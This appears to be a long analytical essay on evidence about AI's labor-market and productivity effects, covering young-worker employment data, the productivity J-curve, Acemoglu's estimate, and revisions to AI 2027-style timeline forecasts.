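In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, which tracks Claude's use across occupations, Anthropic (2026) reported that 49% of jobs had seen at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, barely changed from three months earlier. The figure is cumulative, so repeating a task already done with Claude does not raise it. The lack of growth shows that Claude was not spreading to many new tasks, but people could still have been using it more often for tasks already counted.

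The split between assisting and replacing is also hard to interpret. PPC Land reports that people worked collaboratively with Claude in 53% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February 2026, compared with 52% in November. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more. In an earlier edition, Anthropic classified 77% of such use as automation. That share fell sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the fall to how Anthropic classifies workflows, so it probably doesn't mean that businesses took work back from AI. "Automation" here also means only that someone handed over a task with little further input, and that person may still have a full day's work.

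How much people delegate depends partly on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also asked about 9,700 regular users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were typically above their occupation's observed exposure and below its theoretical exposure. Over a third expected that AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These users are not typical workers, since about 30% have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees.

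### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys with official records to find out whether AI use affects pay and employment. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They then compared how earnings and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

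The differences in earnings, hours and wages were close to zero. The confidence intervals rule out average effects above 2% as of December 2024. Daily users, workers who reported large productivity gains, and each of the 11 occupations also showed no effect.

AI had changed the work itself somewhat more. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided training and a company chatbot, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other workers, but they were too few to affect the average.

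The lack of an effect on pay is less surprising given how little time people saved. *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported an average time saving of 3%. Even if employers had passed the entire gain on to workers, earnings would have risen by only about 3%. The study is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on Danish workers' pay, but weak evidence about current agents, because METR's time horizon has doubled more than five times since the study's records ended. The method would also miss any change that affected users and non-users equally, such as lower pay across a whole occupation.

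### Young workers in the United States

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

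In an August 2026 update to their study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones.

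The 16% and 19% figures were calculated differently, so they don't form a single trend. By the newer measure, the gap widened from 15% to 19% in the 11 months from July 2025.

Although the gap is large for the workers affected, it is small relative to the whole economy. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford researchers' current ADP sample, and the most exposed two-fifths of occupations accounted for 66%. If young workers are distributed across occupations in the same proportions as everyone else, a 19% shortfall amounts to about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. Some of the young people missing from those jobs will also have found other work, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement.

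Employers seem to be cutting back on hiring young people more than they are dismissing them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hires than they used to.

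The decline in the payroll data is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Young people have also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on knowledge learned through practice. We would expect both patterns if AI were replacing some junior work, but neither proves that it is.

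### Whether AI caused the decline

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the decline in exposed occupations to rising interest rates. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for companies that August.

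They also show how a general hiring freeze could look as if it were aimed at young workers. Suppose an occupation employs equal numbers of people of every age and hires nobody for a year. The 22-to-25 group loses its oldest quarter to the next age group and gains no 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by 25%. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. Postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which fits this explanation.

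In reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment in AI-exposed occupations is on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. However, the data do not distinguish young workers from older ones. The researchers also conceded part of the timing argument. Once they controlled for changes at each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall.

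Interest rates explain the start of the decline well but its continuation poorly, since the gap was still widening in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI came into wide use, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys.

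Studies of individual firms disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment in the US fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations had also fallen, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The Danish records may end too early to show a difference, because they stop in December 2024 and the US decline first became significant, after controlling for firm, in that year.

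*Generative AI*, a newer French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, doesn't settle the matter. It reported in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ from that at other firms. But fewer contracts were also ending, so a firm could hire fewer young people while its total employment stayed level.

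Remote work is another possible cause. Lambert and Schindler, whose work the Stanford lab also summarizes, find that it can account for the falling share of junior hires in exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

### Why unemployment has not risen

Unemployment statistics show less sign of an AI effect than the payroll data. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June to August 2026, when a new class of US graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed did not change the conclusion.

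Anthropic likewise found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations with the highest observed exposure. Its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed smaller effects. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes an earlier study by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, that compared five exposure measures. Three showed no difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and two showed a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

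These results are compatible with fewer young people getting jobs in exposed occupations. Someone who doesn't get a job at a software company may take another job or return to school, neither of which raises unemployment. In Anthropic's data, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

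### Indicators of economic transformation

The Stanford lab also tracks 12 indicators that should change if AI begins to cause explosive economic growth. In that scenario, machines replace workers so well that investing in more machines is enough to keep the economy growing. As of May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

One of the two is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which would approach 100% if machines did nearly everything. It is rising, but it has been since long before generative AI, so the "strong" label overstates its value as evidence about AI. Computers and related equipment make up a growing share of business equipment, which is mild evidence, although that share has only returned to its level in the early 2000s. Growth in total factor productivity, the part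 of output growth that more labor and capital cannot explain, is in line with recent years.

These indicators test whether a transformation is already under way, but few forecasts imply that it should be. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 would not expect economy-wide US productivity to jump two years earlier, so the seven negative results provide little evidence about that date.

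### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure scores to forecast productivity directly, with a version of Hulten's theorem. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the proportion of those that firms would find worth automating within ten years, and the average cost saving:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The 20% comes from the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and the 23% from a study of when computer vision would be cheaper than human workers. Early trials of AI in writing and customer support suggested that it saves 27% of labor costs, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labor makes up just over half of the total. Multiplying 20%, 23% and 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite as less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu reduces the estimate further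 because he expects many later tasks to be harder than those in the trials.

The main objection is that the calculation fixes the set of tasks AI can do. The scores describe models from early 2023, and Eloundou and colleagues warned that the scores would miss later capabilities. The cost savings come from equally old tools. The formula also has no term for AI speeding up scientific research, including research on AI itself.

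Changing the inputs shows how much this matters. The right-hand column is only an illustration.

| Input | Acemoglu | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 60% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% |

Roughly doubling each input makes the gain almost ten times as large. Some of the original inputs already look low. Anthropic's observed exposure for computer and mathematical occupations is about 35% of their theoretical exposure, while Acemoglu expected 23% across the economy after ten years. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic counts any sufficiently common use and most occupations are well below 35%.

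Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030 and lets users choose separately how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. Outcomes range from business as usual to growth faster than any in history. The model makes the disagreement with Acemoglu easier to see but doesn't resolve it, because users choose the inputs.

Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable forecast of how much the AI of 2023 would add to productivity as firms adopted it. But it assumes that capabilities will change little, so using it to argue that more capable AI will arrive late would be circular.

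### What a forecaster can infer

Low automation in highly exposed occupations should change a forecast only if the forecaster expected something else. Suppose a forecaster thinks two theories are equally likely, one predicting the Automated Coder in 2028 and the other in 2035. If the early theory implied a 90% chance of no large economic effect by mid-2026 and the late theory implied 98%, observing no large effect would raise the probability of the late theory from 50% to only 52%. These percentages are invented, but the theories' predictions for 2026 would have to differ much more for economic statistics to change the forecast substantially.

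Slow adoption is the obvious reason why they might not disagree much, so places where people already use AI heavily are more informative. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic hardly lacks access to AI or willingness to use it, so the need to direct and check the agents probably accounts for much of what still limits automation there. If employees could safely check less as models improved, that would be a sign of approaching automation that national statistics could not provide.

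Employment data are more useful for forecasts of when most remote jobs will be automated, because that milestone usually depends on employers replacing workers. So far the decline in employment is mainly among people in their early twenties. A forecaster who expects employers to automate most remote work by 2030 should expect the decline to reach experienced workers in exposed occupations well before then. If those workers' employment were still keeping pace in 2028, that would be a much stronger reason to choose a later date than anything in the statistics up to 2026.

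## Why measured output can lag behind what AI can do

Experienced workers could keep their jobs in occupations exposed to AI because AI cannot do the work, or because employers have not yet reorganized to use AI that can do it. National statistics may look the same either way. Economists have a theory of the second case, called the productivity J-curve, in which a useful new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it.

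### How the J-curve works

The theory applies to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries use and which keep improving. To benefit from one, a firm usually has to train staff, redesign its processes and build up data and software. Official output figures omit most of this intangible investment, even though it creates productive capacity.

Syverson (2026), one of the economists who developed the theory, compares two ways a company could use a team of employees. If the company pays them to build an office building, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays them to redesign the organization around AI, statisticians count their labor but no output, so productivity appears to fall. Later, when the new organization helps the company produce more, statisticians count the extra output but don't count the redesigned organization as an asset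 that helped produce it, so they overstate productivity.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of output a year. For three years, it assigns some of them to reorganize its work around AI. Each year a worker spends reorganizing creates an asset worth one unit, which adds 0.2 units of output in every later year.

| Year | Workers reorganizing | Output of the other workers | Output from earlier reorganizing | Measured output | Output including the new asset |
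|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 102 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 6 | 96 | 106 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 8 | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 8 | 108 | 108 |

Measured output per worker falls by 18% and then rises to 8% above its starting level. True productivity never changes, because the last column grows only as fast as the firm's inputs when the new asset is counted among them.

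The dip can also hide a real gain. If AI made the 80 production workers 10% more productive in year 3, measured output would be 90, still 10% below its starting level.

### Correcting the statistics

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, derive a correction for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor and capital combined. For each type of capital, the error in measured growth is

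$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{z} - 1\right)\left(\frac{zI}{Y}\right)(g_I - g_K)$$

Here λ/*z* is the value a firm gains per dollar of visible investment, so the first bracket is the hidden investment that accompanies each visible dollar. The second is visible investment as a share of output. The last is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the existing stock of that capital.

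In another invented example, spending on AI equipment equals 2% of output, and firms make $2 of hidden investment for every dollar of that spending. If spending grows by 30% a year and the accumulated stock by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If spending later reaches 3% of output but grows by only 5% a year, while the stock grows by 15%, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.6 points.

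When investment in hidden capital grows as fast as the stock of that capital, the error in measured growth disappears, however large the stock is. For example, corporate research and development creates large hidden assets, but spending on it has been steady for decades, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no J-curve.

### Evidence from computers, factories and electricity

Investors should pay for a company's intangible assets even when those assets do not appear in its accounts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate their size from stock prices. Earlier research had found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. After correcting for the intangibles that accompany computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

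The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. Monopoly profits or a stock market bubble would also raise share prices, and the calculation would count the excess as hidden capital. This is a serious problem when the method is applied to AI companies at today's valuations.

The correction also does not explain the slowdown in US productivity after 2004. In the 2018 draft, official annual TFP growth fell by 1.23 percentage points and corrected growth fell by 1.68, because official figures had understated growth by more during the preceding boom than during the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later lowered their estimates, and the revised correction adds only about 0.3 points a year between 2004 and 2017.

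*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. One standard deviation more AI use went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A method meant to isolate the effect of AI gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting it, and the researchers do not consider that loss typical. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity over the four years.

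Much of the initial loss was real and not an accounting error. Plants accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants also dropped management practices that had worked well, which explains about half of their loss. The study supports a dip followed by growth, but not a date for the turning point, because the data end in 2022 and do not show when each plant adopted AI. The data cover only industrial AI from before ChatGPT.

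The best-known historical example is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the whole production line. The Taiwanese commentary *巨額投資撐增長 生產力紅利滯後 AI經濟貢獻的兌現悖論* (張, 2026) puts the delay at 40 to 60 years, starting in the 1880s.

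AI could spread much faster than electric motors did, since a firm can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. The comparison also depends on the technology working. Electric motors could already drive machinery while owners were deciding how to arrange it, but forecasters disagree about whether AI can do most office work.

### Whether the upswing has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that US productivity growth had picked up and that the country was entering a "harvest phase". Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that the government had cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept expanding. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% that year, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm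 Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the employment, productivity or inflation figures. He wrote that a J-curve might explain this, but that it might not.

Later data support the more cautious view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth was faster in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, though Newsroom America reports only 0.3% in manufacturing. The two overall figures imply that growth averaged about 1.6% over the preceding three quarters.

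Productivity has still grown faster than in the 2010s. Syverson puts growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5%, but notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the acceleration mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Daniel Rock, another of the J-curve's originators, thinks the machine learning of the 2010s may be contributing. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) reports that he considers generative AI too new to show up in the data yet.

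Syverson also checked whether productivity had accelerated more in sectors that use more AI. It had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Excluding retail, where productivity accelerated despite little use of AI, would make the relationship more than twice as strong, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky.

Strong economic growth does not settle the question either, because building data centers adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and software investment at 9.6%. The J-curve formula predicts that official figures understate productivity when investment grows this rapidly. But the $12 estimate came from companies that bought computers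 and reorganized their own work around them. A few technology companies now buy much of the equipment and rent it out, so each dollar of investment may come with far less reorganization.

A survey of US executives by Baslandze, McClure and colleagues supports this doubt. It found that the typical firm had added little capital per worker and seemed mostly to be renting intangible capital. If the AI company has already made much of the investment, its customers need to make less unmeasured investment themselves, so the dip in their measured productivity should be shallower.

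### Other causes of delay

Even if output were measured perfectly, it could lag behind what AI can do because few firms use AI seriously. Carollo and colleagues report that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Managers' most common reasons for not using it were the cost and the lack of a suitable use. The second reason is ambiguous, since a manager may have overlooked a good use or correctly judged that AI could not do the job.

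Regulation and liability can limit the use of AI that works well. For example, the law may require a hospital to have a doctor sign prescriptions, however accurate its AI model is.

Reorganization takes time because speeding up one task often moves the bottleneck to another. In a randomized trial Buteau describes, with 515 startups in a three-month accelerator, gains on single tasks faded unless founders also changed the surrounding work. Founders who received guidance on reorganizing their operations around AI found more uses for it and earned nearly twice the revenue.

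Missing context and unreliable output are partly gaps in capability, even when a firm could work around them by reorganizing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of a J-curve, because companies have adopted the tools without developing the practices to specify and verify the work. But companies need much of that verification because the AI makes mistakes, and they would have less to prepare if it could find its own context.

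Better AI might do some of the work of reorganizing firms. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes work by Alex Imas and co-authors, who argue that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. If they are right, historical delays are a poor guide to what happens once AI can coordinate work, because electric motors could not help firms redesign their factories.

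### Two readings of the same delay

Optimists think AI can already raise output a great deal and that the gains will follow once firms adapt. Brynjolfsson points to a small group of "power users" who have automated whole streams of work and finish in hours what used to take weeks. If these users are ahead mainly because of how they organize work, others can copy them without waiting for better models.

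The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. They treat AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and describe four stages, each with its own limits on speed: developing capabilities, building products, early adoption, and wider changes to organizations and laws. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. After a new language model is developed, someone must turn it into a legal research tool and then persuade law firms to use it.

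*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that much of the useful capability is still missing. In slides on the argument, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues, as its central claim, that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. It therefore tells readers not to move toward its view after a disappointing model release, or away from it after a breakthrough. Institutions can resist change for a long time. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

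*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the points in *AI as Normal Technology* about reliability, benchmarks and slow adoption in safety-critical fields, but objects that they are used to understate AI's impact. The disagreement is partly about how widely these obstacles apply. Air traffic control is a single regulated system that nobody can easily compete with, whereas a new accounting firm could use AI heavily and take customers from firms that don't. Slow institutions are a good reason to expect delay in medicine or government, but a weaker one in industries that new firms can enter freely.

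### Can the J-curve excuse any result?

No result can count against the theory if a rise in measured productivity is taken to show that AI is working and a fall is taken to show that firms are investing. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) comes close to this reasoning when it answers the question of where the returns on AI are with "it is there, but delayed".

Fortune (2026) reports that executives perceived larger productivity gains than researchers at the San Francisco Fed could find in indicators such as revenue. The researchers attributed the difference to "delayed output realizations". That may be right, but the executives could be overestimating their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did. In that case, the missing output would not appear later.

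The formula is much stricter, because it requires a specific amount of hidden investment. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that for AI to explain a shortfall of 0.55 points in US growth, firms would have needed to make $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times the visible investment in AI.

The hidden investment needed to mask one percentage point of true productivity growth every year also keeps growing, from roughly 1% of output in the first year to 2% in the second and 3% in the third. Holding it at 1% lowers the level of measured output but hides no further growth. A J-curve can therefore explain a few weak years with a small amount of hidden investment, but a forecaster who uses it to explain a weak decade should be able to point to a very large and still-growing effort to reorganize.

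Even a valid explanation for low measured output only removes evidence against AI's capability. Syverson notes that slow measured growth does not show that AI has no effect, but it does not show that AI has a hidden effect either.

### Observations that could separate delay from missing capability

| Observation | If firms are slow to adapt | If AI lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| New firms built around AI | They pull well ahead of older firms using the same models | They run into the same limits as older firms |
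| Results within a firm while the model stays the same | They keep improving as staff reorganize | They level off until a better model arrives |
| Spending on training and process redesign | It is large and rises before output does | It stays small, or firms abandon it after trials |

The evidence on new firms favors the explanation that AI's gains are delayed. Younger plants did better in McElheran and colleagues' study, and the startup trial suggests that organization matters a great deal even for firms with few established routines. But the startups in the trial came from an accelerator, which selects ambitious founders, and doubling a startup's revenue is much easier than doubling an established company's.

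The evidence for slow adaptation is mixed. Manufacturers' dip and later growth fit it. The study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues is evidence against it, because the effect of Claude Code leveled off and then rose sharply when a better model arrived. But individual programmers can change their habits in weeks, so their results may not apply to a company that has to retrain thousands of people.

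The most direct evidence on intangible spending comes from *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026). Firms that increased their AI investment had productivity growth about one percentage point a year faster from 2018 to 2024 (Long, 2026, *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*). The gains were concentrated in AI jobs that build organization capital, such as better business processes, and were especially strong at firms that started with little of it (Babina, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*). This supports the idea that AI pays off through intangible investment, but it is weaker evidence for a long dip in measured productivity, because the gains were already measurable during those years. Firms also chose how much to invest, and well-run ones may have invested more.

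None of these studies covers current agents for long enough to settle the question. The most useful new evidence would come from tracking the same firms through several model releases and recording what they spend on reorganizing. It would also help to separate firms that only buy access to AI from those that rebuild their work around it. Federal Reserve staff (2026) have proposed related indicators for the whole economy, to show whether AI's effects are spreading beyond investment into the labor market and productivity.

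### Why AI companies are different

A forecast of economic growth has to include the whole delay between AI becoming able to do the work and the effect appearing in official statistics. Syverson says that for earlier technologies, official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade. If AI could do most remote work by 2030 and adoption followed that pattern, the full effect might not appear in the statistics until the 2040s.

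A forecast of the Automated Coder can leave out most of these delays. An AI company's engineers can use a new model before customers do, and they don't need a regulator's permission to use it to write code. The milestone also concerns a single company, so it can be reached before national productivity rises.

Some delay remains even there. Engineers who spend months building tools for agents have less time to improve models, which creates a small J-curve, and Anthropic's staff already struggle to read everything their agents produce. But these companies have been adapting for years, and another six months of reorganizing would delay the milestone by about six months.

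Narayanan and Kapoor would object that AI companies face external limits too. They doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement. That claim looks weaker now that METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Computing power remains an external limit on AI research, but hospitals' purchasing rules and law firms' habits do not slow experiments inside an AI company.

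Slow reorganization by customers could still slow AI development indirectly. AI companies need revenue or investors to pay for computing power, and customers who take ten years to reorganize may not spend enough in the meantime. So far this has not been much of a constraint. Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers' revenue has grown extremely fast even though most firms hardly use their products.

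## How published timeline models responded to evidence of limited impact

Slow adoption gives forecasters a reason to keep early dates even when measured effects are small. Their published dates have still moved considerably, often for reasons unrelated to field evidence. The AI Futures Project has documented its changes unusually well, releasing several versions of its model since April 2025 and explaining most of the revisions.

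### Five kinds of response

Forecasters who find that AI helps with real work less than their model implied can do at least five things:

- They can set the evidence aside. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the coding speed of engineers at leading AI companies. As Lifland and colleagues explain, he treated 1.04x, the lower result of METR's late-2025 trial, as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought selection had biased its figures downward.
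- They can discount the benchmark trend. In the April 2025 model, Eli Lifland required an 80% time horizon of ten years before he would call coding automated, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real jobs. His colleague Nikola Jurkovic required only 1.5 months.
- They can change a parameter. In December 2025 the project cut the amount by which it expected AI to speed up research before coding was fully automated.
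- They can change the anchor. In August 2026 the project added coding uplift and company revenue to its time-horizon anchor.
- They can say in advance what evidence would change their minds, as Ryan Greenblatt did in April 2026 for a confirmed fourfold speed-up at Anthropic.

Kokotajlo had good reason to choose a figure above 1.04x, but METR's trial gave him no reason to choose 2x over 1.3x. He also considered the 4x average from Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labor. His figure therefore depends mostly on people's judgments of how much AI helps.

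### What moved the medians

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Some newspapers compared 2027 with the project's revised medians, which made the revisions look bigger than they were. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians.

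The table combines that history with later updates. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date | Change in median | Main reason given | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland, AGI: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" | Modeling and field |
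| August 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI: 2028 to end of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's view | Mostly benchmarks |
| November 2025 | Lifland, AGI: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | Modeling |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid 2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid 2030 | New time-horizon data | Benchmarks |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder: mid 2028 to November 2027 | Three anchors that agreed, and the pace of progress relative to *AI 2027* | Mixed |
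| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher: about the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Mostly field |

The July 2025 change is the only one in which field evidence of a small effect clearly pushed a date back. "Downlift" evidently refers to METR's finding, published that month, that AI had slowed experienced developers down. Lifland did not say how much of the two-year delay came from that finding and how much from fixing the model.

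Kokotajlo's move a month later had more to do with benchmarks. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but did not include the very large jumps he had considered possible.

### The speed-up that AI 2027 assumed

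The model behind the scenario predicted when AI would reach "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. It included a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder existed.

The dates depended heavily on what happened in between. The model raised the speed-up by equal proportions for equal steps of progress, so halfway to the superhuman coder it would be

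$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.1$$

AI would thus be tripling the pace of algorithmic research while people still did much of the coding. This is a strong assumption about real work, and nobody had measured anything like it in 2025.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He mainly objected that its structure lacked a strong conceptual justification and did not fit past data well, which he considered worse than having the wrong parameters.

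In one test that bears directly on real-world automation, he ran the model's speed-up formula backward and found that AI research in 2025 should already have been at least 60% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, one of the model's makers, estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. The model's result was therefore inconsistent with its makers' beliefs about the present, even before anyone compared it with a field trial.

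AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes this point and attributes the poor fit largely to a bug in how the model filled in the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. Fixing the bug pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

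They did not settle their dispute about the shape of the time-horizon trend. The project gave 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

With *T* at 4.5 months and *d* at 0.9, the total can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time. titotal pointed out that this happens whatever the starting horizon, even a few nanoseconds.

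In reply, the project argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, because the horizon measures human working time. If such an AI ever arrives, growth in the horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the formula was too aggressive at shorter ones.

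The shape of the curve largely determines how much a discount for real work can delay the forecast. Lifland's ten-year requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, so reaching it takes 6.3 more doublings. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those doublings add 28 months. On the superexponential curve, they add less than eight months because they come at the end, when doublings are fastest.

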